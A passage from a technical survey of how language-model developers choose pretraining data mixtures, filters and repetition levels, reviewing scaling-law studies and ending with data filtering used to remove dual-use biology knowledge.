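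The estimate is crude because it uses the same weights for every text. Belenki and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor for a mixture is also a weighted average of the ideal predictors for each domain, but with weights that depend on the preceding text. If a passage is 100 times as likely in code as on the web, and the mixture is half code and half web, the code predictor should get 99% of the weight, but the simple average gives it 50%. The simple average therefore predicts the size of the loss badly, though it ranks mixtures well.

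They correct this by adding the estimated losses to the mixture weights as inputs to the regression. They fitted several regressions to 280M proxies trained on 25 mixtures of the seven SlimPajama domains, then tested them on 48 other mixtures. For the average loss over all 18 validation sets, adding the estimated losses raised the rank correlation of linear regression from 0.65 to 0.95 and that of boosted trees from 0.81 to 0.95. The estimates from the seven experts, without any regression, reached 0.89, the same as the exponential law fitted to all 25 mixtures.

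The gain is largest for the regressions that performed worst with 25 runs, so it may shrink as swarms grow. Nobody has shown that it holds for hundreds of domains. Marin would need 200 experts, and its smallest buckets might not have enough text to train one.

Another approach is to choose the swarm's mixtures more carefully. With two domains and a straight-line fit, the uncertainty in the slope depends on how far apart the runs are. Four runs with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% code give a slope with five times the variance of four runs split between 0% and 100%. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, extend this idea to the 17 domains of RegMix, with methods that statisticians developed for recipes and chemical blends. They start from the model

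loss = Σ_i β_i p_i + Σ_{i<j} β_ij p_i p_j,

in which β_ij measures how far the effect of combining two domains departs from the sum of their separate effects. They then look for the set of runs that minimizes the average variance of the predictions. Because they don't know in advance whether the pairwise terms matter, they choose a set that works well with or without them. Most of the shares in it are 0%, 50% or 100%, whereas random draws give many domains a small share.

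In a simulation, these designs ranked the mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models as well as the original 512 runs did, with about 25% fewer runs. But Mao and Du generated the simulated losses from their own fitted model, which favors designs made for that model. They also assume that every mixture is possible and takes the same resources to run. A run on 100% Enron emails, one of the Pile's smallest domains at 1.76 GiB, would probably have to repeat data to reach 1 billion tokens.

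Mao and Du's fit to the real RegMix runs, with a penalty that removed weak terms, ranked the 1-billion-parameter models with a correlation of 0.975, about the same as LightGBM. The strongest pairwise terms all involve Pile-CC, which consists of web pages. Combining web pages with ArXiv papers, biomedical papers, legal opinions or code gives a lower loss than the separate effects would suggest. Mao and Du take this as a sign that these domains complement web text.

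If the score is the loss on Pile-CC, as in the original RegMix test, diminishing returns to web text could instead account for much of the pattern. Because the shares sum to one, p_i² equals p_i minus the sum of p_i p_j over all the other domains. A loss that depends only on the share of web text, with diminishing returns, would therefore appear in this model as equal negative terms between web text and every other domain. The four strongest terms are similar, from −2.24 to −2.62.

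A third option is to choose the runs one after another. A Gaussian process shows where its predictions are least certain, and *MixAtlas* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, treats those regions as the most informative places for new runs. *Nemotron-CLIMB* also alternates between training proxies and updating a predictor. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) let the procedure choose the next model's size as well as its mixture, weighing the compute a run needs against what it would reveal about the target. This addresses their main worry, that small proxies favor easy text and undervalue complex reasoning they can't yet learn.

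Chen, Ouyang and colleagues report finding the best mixture more than five times as fast as RegMix, but in instruction fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, not in pretraining. Choosing runs in sequence also means that the models can't all train at once, which is the main practical advantage of a swarm. Giving that up isn't worthwhile for 75 proxies with 30 million parameters, but it makes more sense when each proxy has a billion parameters or more and the team has enough compute for only a few dozen.

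## Checking whether the best mixture changes with model size

A swarm of small models can find the best mixture for small models, but using that mixture for a large model assumes that the optimum doesn't change with model size. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues lists limited transfer between models among the field's open problems. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, few studies have examined such transfer systematically. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the scaling curves of different corpora cross, so developers can't assume that the optimum is fixed.

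A mixture chosen on a smaller model can also work well on a larger one without being the best for it. *MergeMix* (2026) found a mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter one, where it beat a manually tuned mixture. But the paper did not include a search for the larger model's best mixture, so the test can't show whether the best mixture differed between the two sizes.

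### The additive and joint laws

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, add the mixture to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in two ways. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here h_i is the share of domain i, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The mixture has a term of its own, and the size and token terms are the same for every mixture. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture:

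L = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + (Σ_i a_i h_i)^p/N^α + (Σ_i b_i h_i)^q/D^β.

At the best mixture, moving a little weight from one domain to another doesn't change the loss. The derivative ∂L/∂h_i must therefore be equal for all the domains in use. For the additive law it is

∂L/∂h_i = −C_i γ_i h_i^(γ_i−1)/(Σ_j C_j h_j^γ_j)².

Neither N nor D appears, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The joint law adds two terms to this derivative:

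p·a_i(Σ_j a_j h_j)^(p−1)/N^α + q·b_i(Σ_j b_j h_j)^(q−1)/D^β.

These terms differ between domains and shrink as the model and the training run grow, so the balance between domains shifts. The best mixture stays fixed only in special cases, such as when all the a_i are equal and all the b_i are equal.

Take an invented example with only web text and code, where h is the share of code and x is model size as a multiple of the proxy's:

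L = 2 + 1/(√h + √(1−h)) + (1 + 0.23h)/x^0.3.

The best share of code is 25% at proxy size, 35% at 10 times that size, 42% at 100 times and 46% at 1,000 times. It approaches 50%, which would be the best share at every size without the 0.23h. Keeping the proxy's 25% raises the loss by about 0.005 at 10 times the size and 0.018 at 1,000 times. Keeping the proxy's mixture can therefore have a small effect on the loss even when the optimum changes a lot.

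### Tests at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on SlimPajama's seven domains. They used 60 mixtures at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. They then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on four other mixtures:

| Domain | Average error, additive law | Average error, joint law |
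|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The joint law had a lower average error than the additive law, 1.30% compared with 1.39%, but only because it did better on ArXiv and Wikipedia. The additive law did better on the other five domains. The joint law has 33 coefficients for the seven domains, 14 more than the additive law, and the extra coefficients may have partly fitted noise. In a smaller experiment with four domains of the Pile, the joint law predicted the losses of 1.3-billion-parameter models better on every domain.

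Both laws are accurate by the usual standards, but a 1% error on a loss of 2 is 0.02, about as much as ignoring the shift adds to the developer's loss in the invented example. A small prediction error therefore isn't enough to show whether the best mixture changes with model size.

The prediction test also included a 7-billion-parameter model, but on only one mixture. Like Marin's large run, it therefore provides little evidence about how to choose between mixtures at that size.

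In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each, using a different mixture for each model. They used the additive law to choose two of the mixtures, one to minimize the average loss on the seven domains and the other to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a set of instruction examples. The other two were equal shares and SlimPajama's default. Each optimized mixture did best on the loss it was meant to reduce. The OpenHermes mixture also scored 37% on MMLU, while the default scored 25%, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that small runs can find a useful mixture for a larger model. But it doesn't show whether the best mixture changes with model size, because the additive law assumes that it doesn't and none of the four mixtures came from a search at 7 billion parameters.

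The joint law had a clearer advantage for models that handle both text and images. At 8 billion parameters, its errors were lower than the additive law's on all three kinds of data: plain text, captioned images, and documents that interleave text with images. It predicted that larger models need more plain text and that longer runs need fewer interleaved documents. Even so, using the joint law to choose a separate mixture for each model size worked about as well as using the additive law's single mixture for all sizes. The best mixture may have changed with scale, but apparently too little to affect performance much.

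### Why competition for capacity isn't enough

The laws of Shukor and colleagues don't explain why the best mixture would change with model size. Dai and Zheng offer an explanation based on their theory that domains share common skills, differ in rare ones and compete for a model's limited capacity.

In their theory, the k-th most common skill in domain i has a frequency proportional to k^(−α_i). If the model learns the x_i most common skills in the domain, the missing ones cause a loss of c_i/x_i^b_i, where b_i = α_i − 1. Leaving aside the shared skills, which the model always learns, training looks for

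the minimum of Σ_i h_i c_i/x_i^b_i, subject to Σ_i x_i ≤ N.

If there are two domains with equal c_i and b_i = 1, each domain's capacity is proportional to the square root of its share of the mixture. Code then gets a third of the capacity at a 20% share and half at a 50% share.

Competition alone doesn't make the best mixture depend on model size. Suppose the developer wants to minimize a weighted average of the domain losses, with weights w_i. If the training shares h_i equal w_i, training minimizes that average, so the best mixture would match the developer's weights at every model size. In Shukor and colleagues' fits, however, the best mixture differed from the target weights unless the target was a single domain.

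Dai and Zheng therefore add a loss from limited data. Even if a model has room for a skill, it learns the skill imperfectly from a few examples. The loss on domain i becomes

L_i = c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D·h_i)^a_i + E_i.

The data term is large for domains that are hard to learn, which is a reason to give them more than their target weight. The best mixture is a compromise between the target weights and a mixture with more data from these domains, and the compromise depends on scale.

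Suppose the developer values two domains equally, but A_i is four times as large for one as for the other. If a_i and b_i are both 1 and the c_i are equal, the capacity term is smallest when the domain with the larger A_i has a 50% share, and the data term is smallest when it has 67%. A larger model trained on the same number of tokens has a smaller capacity term, so the optimum moves towards 67%. Training the same model on more tokens moves the optimum towards 50%. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, the optimum doesn't move in this example, although it would if the two terms shrank at different rates. Proxies trained with a different number of tokens per parameter from the target's could therefore show a shift that has little to do with model size.

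Dai and Zheng tested their formula on four Pile domains. They fitted it to 200-million-parameter models trained on 8 billion tokens, then used the theory to predict the best mixture for a 700-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens. The predicted mixture gave a lower loss than both the best mixture for the small models and the additive law's mixture.

In another test, with SlimPajama's seven domains, they scaled up from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. The predicted mixture again beat the one optimized for the small models, and it tied with the additive law's mixture, which Shukor and colleagues had obtained with models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A fixed mixture can evidently do well if it was obtained with models close to the target's size.

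Tokens per parameter fell from 40 to 23 between the two scales in the four-domain test and from 82 to 30 in the seven-domain test. The theory implies that this drop could account for some of the shift.

### CAMEL at 55 billion parameters

Li, Gu and Zhang also start from limited capacity. Their law, CAMEL, describes the training data as a blend of hidden domains, as Ye and colleagues did for validation data. If η_i is the share of hidden domain i and M is the model's size, the law is

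L = C + Σ_i K_i/(η_i^α_i · M^β_i).

If all the β_i were equal, M would scale every term by the same factor and the best mixture would not change. When they differ, hidden domains whose losses fall more slowly as model size increases carry more weight in larger models. The derivation assumes that the β_i are nearly equal, but the effect of even a small difference grows with size. If two of the β_i differ by 0.05, the relative importance of their terms changes by about a quarter over a hundredfold increase in size.

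To check that domains improve at different rates as models grow, Li, Gu and Zhang trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and knowledge-rich text such as textbooks. On knowledge, the largest model's improvement over the smallest was 4.3 times the middle model's, but on mathematics it was only 2.4 times.

CAMEL was fitted to mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active for each token. The target model had 55 billion parameters, with 1.2 billion active. The mixture varied only in a final stage of 20 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining. The experiments at each size used 11 mixtures: a human-designed one and ten versions of it, each with one of five domains raised or lowered by a fifth. A second formula converts validation losses into benchmark scores.

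The table gives the target model's scores in percent, with an added column that leaves out HumanEval, the code-writing test, from the weighted average:

| Source of the mixture | Weighted average | HumanEval | Average without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design, tuned on the target | 49.6 | 35.4 | 52.1 |
| Small models, with no adjustment for size | 51.4 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 51.9 | 35.3 | 54.8 |
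| Shukor and colleagues' law | 52.6 | 42.1 | 54.5 |
| CAMEL | 53.2 | 45.1 | 54.6 |

CAMEL has the best average, but its lead over the law of Ye and colleagues comes entirely from HumanEval. That test has only 164 problems, so a score near 40% has a sampling error of almost four points. Without HumanEval, the three laws are nearly tied, and all are about two points ahead of the mixture taken directly from small models. When Li, Gu and Zhang optimized for mathematics instead, CAMEL beat the small-model mixture by 4.9 points but Shukor and colleagues' law by only 0.3. Using runs at several sizes seems to matter more than the choice of formula. But they cite DoReMi for the small-model baseline, so the search method may have differed too.

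CAMEL's fitted law predicts that the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. Confirming this trend at 55 billion parameters would have required training enough mixtures at that size to find the optimum directly.

### AutoScale and longer runs

A large run usually has more tokens as well as more parameters, and the optimum can shift with the number of tokens alone. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, trained a 774-million-parameter model on the seven domains of RedPajama. They optimized one mixture for runs of 0.3 billion tokens and another for runs of 1.2 billion. Each mixture outperformed the other at the length it was optimized for.

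They explain this by different rates of saturation. Suppose n_i tokens from domain i leave a loss of β_i/n_i^γ_i, and the total loss is the sum over domains. At the optimum, one more token from any domain must reduce the loss equally, so

β_i γ_i/n_i^(γ_i+1) = λ

for every domain, with the same λ. As the budget grows, λ falls and n_i grows in proportion to λ^(−1/(γ_i+1)). Domains with a small γ_i, which saturate slowly, therefore take a growing share of the tokens. In their experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, while the more varied Common Crawl text kept reducing the loss in longer ones.

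The optimal amounts at two budgets are then enough to predict the optimum at any larger budget:

n_i(third) = n_i(second) × (n_i(second)/n_i(first))^k,

where k is the same for every domain and makes the amounts add up to the new budget. For example, suppose the best use of 100 million tokens is 50 million each from Wikipedia and the web, and the best use of 300 million is 100 million from Wikipedia and 200 million from the web. Wikipedia's amount has doubled and the web's has quadrupled. Repeating this step gives 200 and 800 million tokens for a budget of one billion, so Wikipedia's share has gone from 50% to 33% to 20%.

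Kang and colleagues report that the extrapolated mixture reduced the 774-million-parameter model's perplexity at least 28% faster than the other methods they compared. Their longest runs used 10 billion tokens, so this result is weak evidence about runs of several trillion.

The choice of formula matters a great deal when extrapolating far beyond the tested scales. If the rule in *AutoScale* held indefinitely, the domain that saturates most slowly would eventually take up almost the whole mixture. Under the joint law, the optimal mixture converges as parameters and tokens both grow. The two formulas could agree closely at every scale a team can test and still predict very different optimal mixtures at the target scale.

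### Merged models as proxies

A team can avoid some of this extrapolation if it can test mixtures on larger models without a full training run for each. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this by averaging the parameters of a few trained models. They argue that tiny proxies are too weak for evaluating data for mathematics and code.

Their method, DeMix, starts from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of general text. They make seven copies and train each on a different dataset, mixed half and half with general text to preserve basic abilities. To imitate a mixture with shares α_i, they average the copies' parameters Θ_i:

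Θ_mix = Σ_i α_i Θ_i.

Testing another mixture then requires no training, only a benchmark run that takes 0.3 GPU-hours. Training a proxy on 2 billion tokens takes 46.

To check the rankings, they trained 96 reference models on random mixtures for 50 billion tokens each:

| Proxies | Total tokens | General tasks | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
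| 112 trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 112 merged from seven models trained on 30 billion tokens each | 211 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The last four columns give the Spearman correlation with the reference models. Merging matched the longer-trained proxies with less than a sixth of the tokens.

However, every proxy in this table has 1.7 billion parameters, so the experiment shows the harm of training proxies too briefly, not of making them too small. The briefly trained proxies' rankings were worst on general tasks. On mathematics their rankings were good overall, but among the best quarter of the reference models, where ranking matters most, the correlation fell to −0.20.

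Merging also distorts some of the effects it is meant to measure. In a test with one mathematics dataset and one code dataset, Li, Zhao and colleagues compared merged models with models trained on the actual mixtures. After 50 billion tokens, cutting the share of code from 80% to 20% lowered the merged model's code score from 33.2 to 14.3. With training on the actual mixtures, the score fell only from 33.0 to 27.4. DeMix may therefore exaggerate how much a skill declines when the share of its data is reduced.

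The team also trained models with 8 billion parameters on the mixtures from DeMix, RegMix, Nemotron-CLIMB and two simple baselines. The average ranks of the 12 mixtures at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters have a Spearman correlation of about 0.84. The best DeMix mixture at the smaller size came second at the larger one. The fivefold increase in size changed which mixture ranked first, but most of the good mixtures stayed near the top.

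### Comparing the optimum at three sizes

A team can look for a moving optimum before the large run by searching for it separately at three sizes:

1. Train models of, say, 30, 150 and 750 million parameters on the same set of mixtures. Keep the tokens per parameter and the number of passes over each domain the same.
2. Fit the same kind of regression at each size and find its best mixture.
3. Repeat each fit on random resamples of the runs, to see how far the optimum moves by chance.
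4. Compare the three optima, and estimate how much worse the largest proxies would be with the smallest ones' best mixture.

With seven domains, the rule of Chen, Murray and colleagues requires 24 runs per size. At 100 tokens per parameter, all 72 runs across three sizes would use less than 1% of the compute in the main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. If less compute is available, the middle size is the best one to cut runs from, because Li, Gu and Zhang got the most accurate predictions from CAMEL when they put more runs at the smallest and largest sizes than in between.

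Resampling matters because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. In the invented example with web text and code, moving the share of code eight percentage points above or below the proxy's optimum raises the loss by only about 0.005. If the fit can't detect differences that small, an apparent shift in the best share of code from 25% to 35% could easily be noise.

Three sizes are better than two because the team can extrapolate from the two smaller sizes and check whether the prediction holds at the largest. Zhou and colleagues extrapolate over run length in a similar way, predicting the best mixture for a full-length run from the best mixtures for several shorter ones.

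If the optimal mixture shifts by no more than the noise, or if using the old mixture hardly raises the loss, the team can keep a single mixture. If the optimum moves steadily in one direction as model size increases, a law that includes model size is worth fitting, and the team should train the largest proxies its compute budget allows on both the old mixture and the one the law predicts. Even a stable optimum may change at a larger size, because the larger model may abruptly start allocating capacity to a domain that received little or none at all three smaller sizes.

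## Predicting the effects of filtering and repeating data

Unlike reweighting, filtering shrinks the supply of text as it raises average quality, so a long training run has to repeat the remaining documents several times.

Filtering can remove most of the available data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied common filters to a sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most web corpora are built. The rules used for RefinedWeb left 13% of the tokens, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline left 2.1%. Training on as many tokens as the whole sample contains would therefore take almost eight passes over the RefinedWeb subset, or about 48 over the DCLM subset. To choose a filter, a developer has to know how much a model gains from a tenth pass over a good document, compared with a first pass over a mediocre one.

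### Utility that decays with repetition

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, worked out an answer for models that learn to match images with captions. They start from an ordinary scaling law for a model's error y after n training samples:

y = a·n^b + d.

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b, which is negative, is the utility of the data. The further b lies below zero, the faster the error falls. Leaving d aside, one more sample changes the error by

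dy/dn = b·y/n.

They then assume that b moves towards zero each time the model sees the same data again. If τ is the number of passes that halves it, the utility on pass k is

b_k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ).

Within one pass b_k is constant, so going from n_(k−1) to n_k samples multiplies the error by (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k). Multiplying these factors for all the passes gives

y_k = a·n₁^(b₁) · (n₂/n₁)^(b₂) · … · (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k) + d.

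The utility of a mixture of pools can be estimated by averaging the pools' utilities, because one sample from each of two pools has almost the same effect as two samples of average utility. With p pools of equal size, the half-life of each becomes p times longer, because the model learns by comparing each caption with many images, and a larger pool provides new pairings even when the images repeat. Language models don't learn from such pairings, so the longer half-life may not apply to them.

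Goyal and colleagues ranked 128 million image-caption pairs from the DataComp benchmark with an automatic quality score, split the top 40% into four pools of about 12.8 million, and trained models on each pool for two to ten passes. The fitted utility ranged from −0.18 for the best pool to −0.10 for the fourth. After about four passes, the best pool's utility had fallen below the fourth pool's.

They used these separate curves to predict the best filter for each training length, without training on any combination of pools. Keeping the top 10% should be best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Models trained on the combinations showed the same shift, with the top 10% best at 32 million samples and the top 30% best at 640 million. A widely used filter that keeps a tenth of the data was 7.5 points better than no filter at 128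 million samples, but worse beyond about 450 million, or 35 passes over the filtered data.

### A strict and a loose filter

Take two invented pools of 10 million samples each. Pool A has a utility of −0.20, pool B has −0.14, and both have a half-life of two passes. A strict filter keeps only A. A loose filter keeps both, which gives an average utility of −0.17 and a half-life of four passes. With a = 1, d = 0 and n in millions, the formula gives these errors:

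| Samples in the run | Passes, strict | Error, strict | Passes, loose | Error, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.676 |
| 20 million | 2 | 0.572 | 1 | 0.601 |
| 40 million | 4 | 0.538 | 2 | 0.544 |
| 80 million | 8 | 0.526 | 4 | 0.503 |

Small runs that never repeat data favor filters that are too strict for the large run. A team that compared the filters in a run of 10 million samples would choose the strict one by a comfortable margin, and extra seeds would only make the team more confident in that choice. As with scarce domains, the remedy is to shrink the pool along with the run, so that the proxy makes as many passes over its data as the target does. But Goyal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fitted utilities and half-lives would be the same for a pool 100 times larger.

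### Repeated text

For text, the usual rule of thumb comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). As *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, the first few repeated passes over web text are almost as good as new data, and later ones add little. Developers often set the limit at about four passes, which is also the repetition cap in Olmix.

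The 2023 law counts repeated tokens at a discount. In Goyal and colleagues' notation, k passes over U unique tokens are worth

U(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(k−1))

fresh tokens, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ were 0.9, four passes would be worth 3.4 passes of new text, and no number of passes could be worth more than ten.

This sum only rises, so the law can't predict that another pass will do harm, although in practice another pass can. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text and found that the loss began to rise after enough passes. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left most of their own overfitted runs out of the fit.

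A newer law, which Lovelace and colleagues published in 2026, adds a penalty for overfitting. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, generally found that it fitted their runs better than two other recent laws:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R−1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ.

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes. After a single pass the last term is zero, which leaves the standard scaling law. With more passes, the last term adds a penalty that grows with model size and shrinks as the number of unique tokens increases.

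If this law is right, a proxy has the same repetition penalty as the target only if it matches the target's N/U^γ as well as its number of passes. When γ is close to 1, that means keeping the ratio of parameters to unique tokens fixed. If only the number of passes matches, a smaller model trained on the same text has a smaller penalty and understates the harm of repetition for the target. A model as large as the target but trained on a smaller pool has a larger penalty and overstates the harm.

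Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this dependence on size directly in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, by comparing models trained on 100, 200 and 300 million unique tokens with models trained on 400 million. Having less unique text harmed larger models more, whereas the standard law predicts the same harm at every size.

### Better regularization for repeated data

Much of the harm from repetition comes from training settings that developers chose for single-pass runs. The main one is weight decay, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the standard value of 0.1. With standard weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one on the same 200 million tokens. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number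 of passes for each model size, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, which is a very large effect compared with the usual differences between corpora. They then added a second training objective, predicting the next token after hiding some of the input at random. They estimated that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. It lowered the loss by only 0.006 at 72 million parameters but by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, so the technique would have looked hardly worthwhile in a small proxy experiment.

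Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, unique tokens and passes. They found that the best weight decay is roughly proportional to

N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87.

Going from 2 to 32 passes multiplies it by about six, and a tenfold increase in model size multiplies it by 2.5. With fixed settings and 100 million unique tokens, the earlier recipe's loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then rose. Adjusting the settings and averaging the predictions of several models brought the loss below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

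Comparisons of filters can therefore err in either direction. Runs too short to repeat data favor strict filters. Runs that repeat data with weight decay left at 0.1 favor loose filters, because models overfit the strictly filtered corpus. A fair test needs the right number of passes over the data and settings tuned for each filter.

### How strict a filter should be for a large language model

With suitable changes to the training recipe, strict filtering can remain the better choice well beyond four passes. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a superset ten times larger, across compute budgets that differ by orders of magnitude. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where a model trained repeatedly on a small, information-dense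 subset stayed ahead of one trained only on new, randomly chosen text. Doubling the training on that subset to 200 billion tokens raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 2.08 points, more than twice the improvement at 350 million parameters. These models were probably still far from overfitting, which may explain why the larger one gained more even if larger models suffer more from repetition.

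Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, take an approach much like Goyal and colleagues' and apply it to language models. They sorted web text into six bands by quality and modeled training as the accumulation of information:

I = Σ_d f_d · M_d · log K · (1 − exp(−λR_d/log K)).

- K is the number of tokens in the run.
- M_d is the number of unique tokens from band d, and R_d is the number of passes over them.
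- f_d is the information per token, which is higher for better bands.
- λ sets how quickly a model exhausts a document. It rises with model size, so repeats lose their value sooner for larger models.

The loss is then a power law in I. Liu, Zhou and colleagues fitted this law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the losses for new recipes and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted losses that were too low for the large models when data was repeated.

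The fitted law recommends looser filtering as models get larger and training runs get longer. For a 300-billion-token run with a 500-billion-token source, it recommends drawing 76% of the training tokens from the top 5% of documents at 1.2 billion parameters, but 55% at 7 billion. If the 7-billion-parameter model trains on a trillion tokens, the recommended share drops to 40%, which still means about 16 passes over those documents. These recipes are mostly untested. The team trained models on a recommended recipe only at 2.5 billion parameters, where it beat the preset alternatives. Across 25 new recipes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, so the law is much better at predicting the loss than at distinguishing between similar recipes.

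Comparing runs early in training can be misleading. Of two 850-million-parameter runs, one repeated the top 5% of documents about 16 times and the other about 10 times. They had similar losses early in training, but the run with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse.

### When no filter is best

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filtering at all. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. They varied model size and training length, and tuned weight decay. They then measured the average loss on three other datasets: English web text, educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style writing.

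At low compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it became the best after enough training, even though most of it failed a simple test for English. At 15 million parameters, it looked unlikely ever to overtake the data from the four looser filters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small one the two compete for the same capacity. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been randomly shuffled.

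Proxies with 15 to 30 million parameters, which seemed large enough for ranking mixtures, are apparently too small for deciding how strictly to filter, because a model that size may never show the crossover, however long it trains.

The size of the data pool also affects when filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues took samples of up to 10 billion tokens and measured how long a model must train on unfiltered text to beat the best loss it can reach, at any run length, with the RefinedWeb filters. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model reached that point with the smallest sample but not with the largest. Shrinking the pool but not the model in a proxy experiment will therefore lead to dropping the filter too early.

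For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that the unfiltered text will overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They got similar answers from two extrapolations, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. By the 6ND rule, using that much compute in four passes would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about a millionth of that compute, so the 10³⁰ figure is a very long extrapolation, and filtering still makes sense for current runs.

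The result is compatible with that of Fang and colleagues, who compared repeated passes over strictly filtered text with a single pass over a larger set. Mohri and colleagues instead trained on each dataset for as long as it helped. Strict filtering works better while compute is the limit, but worse once the model has learned most of what the filtered text contains.

### Filtering to remove an ability

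Developers also use filters to keep a model from learning certain things, such as knowledge that could help people cause serious harm. These filters usually remove only a small part of the corpus, so repetition is a minor issue. Their effect depends mainly on how much the model still learns from related text and from documents the filter misses.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on dual-use biology topics. Their pipeline first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, then passes them to a trained classifier. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the main corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

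The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to score each answer separately, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text that had been removed, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. Because all the models were the same size, the experiment can't show how the effect changes with scale, which O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work.

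Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, varied the scale. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their method labels individual tokens and ignores the medical ones when updating the model. In one variant, it also replaces them in the input with a placeholder. For the same loss on medical text, this did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

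The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is a filtered run's compute divided by that of an unfiltered run with the same loss on medical text. The slowdown grew with scale for both methods. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. The second figure is probably an extrapolation. If the models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any model in the experiments.

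A slowdown that grows is what one would expect if filtering makes the loss fall more slowly as compute increases. Suppose the reducible part of the loss on medical text falls as C^(−α) without the filter and as C^(−α′) with it, where α′ is smaller. A filtered run with compute C then matches an unfiltered run with compute C^(α′/α), and the slowdown is

C^(1 − α′/α).

If α′ is two-thirds of α, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. But the filtered model's loss also keeps falling, so the model can get better at the subject even as the filter becomes more effective by this measure. A safety decision depends on the model's final capability, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered model.

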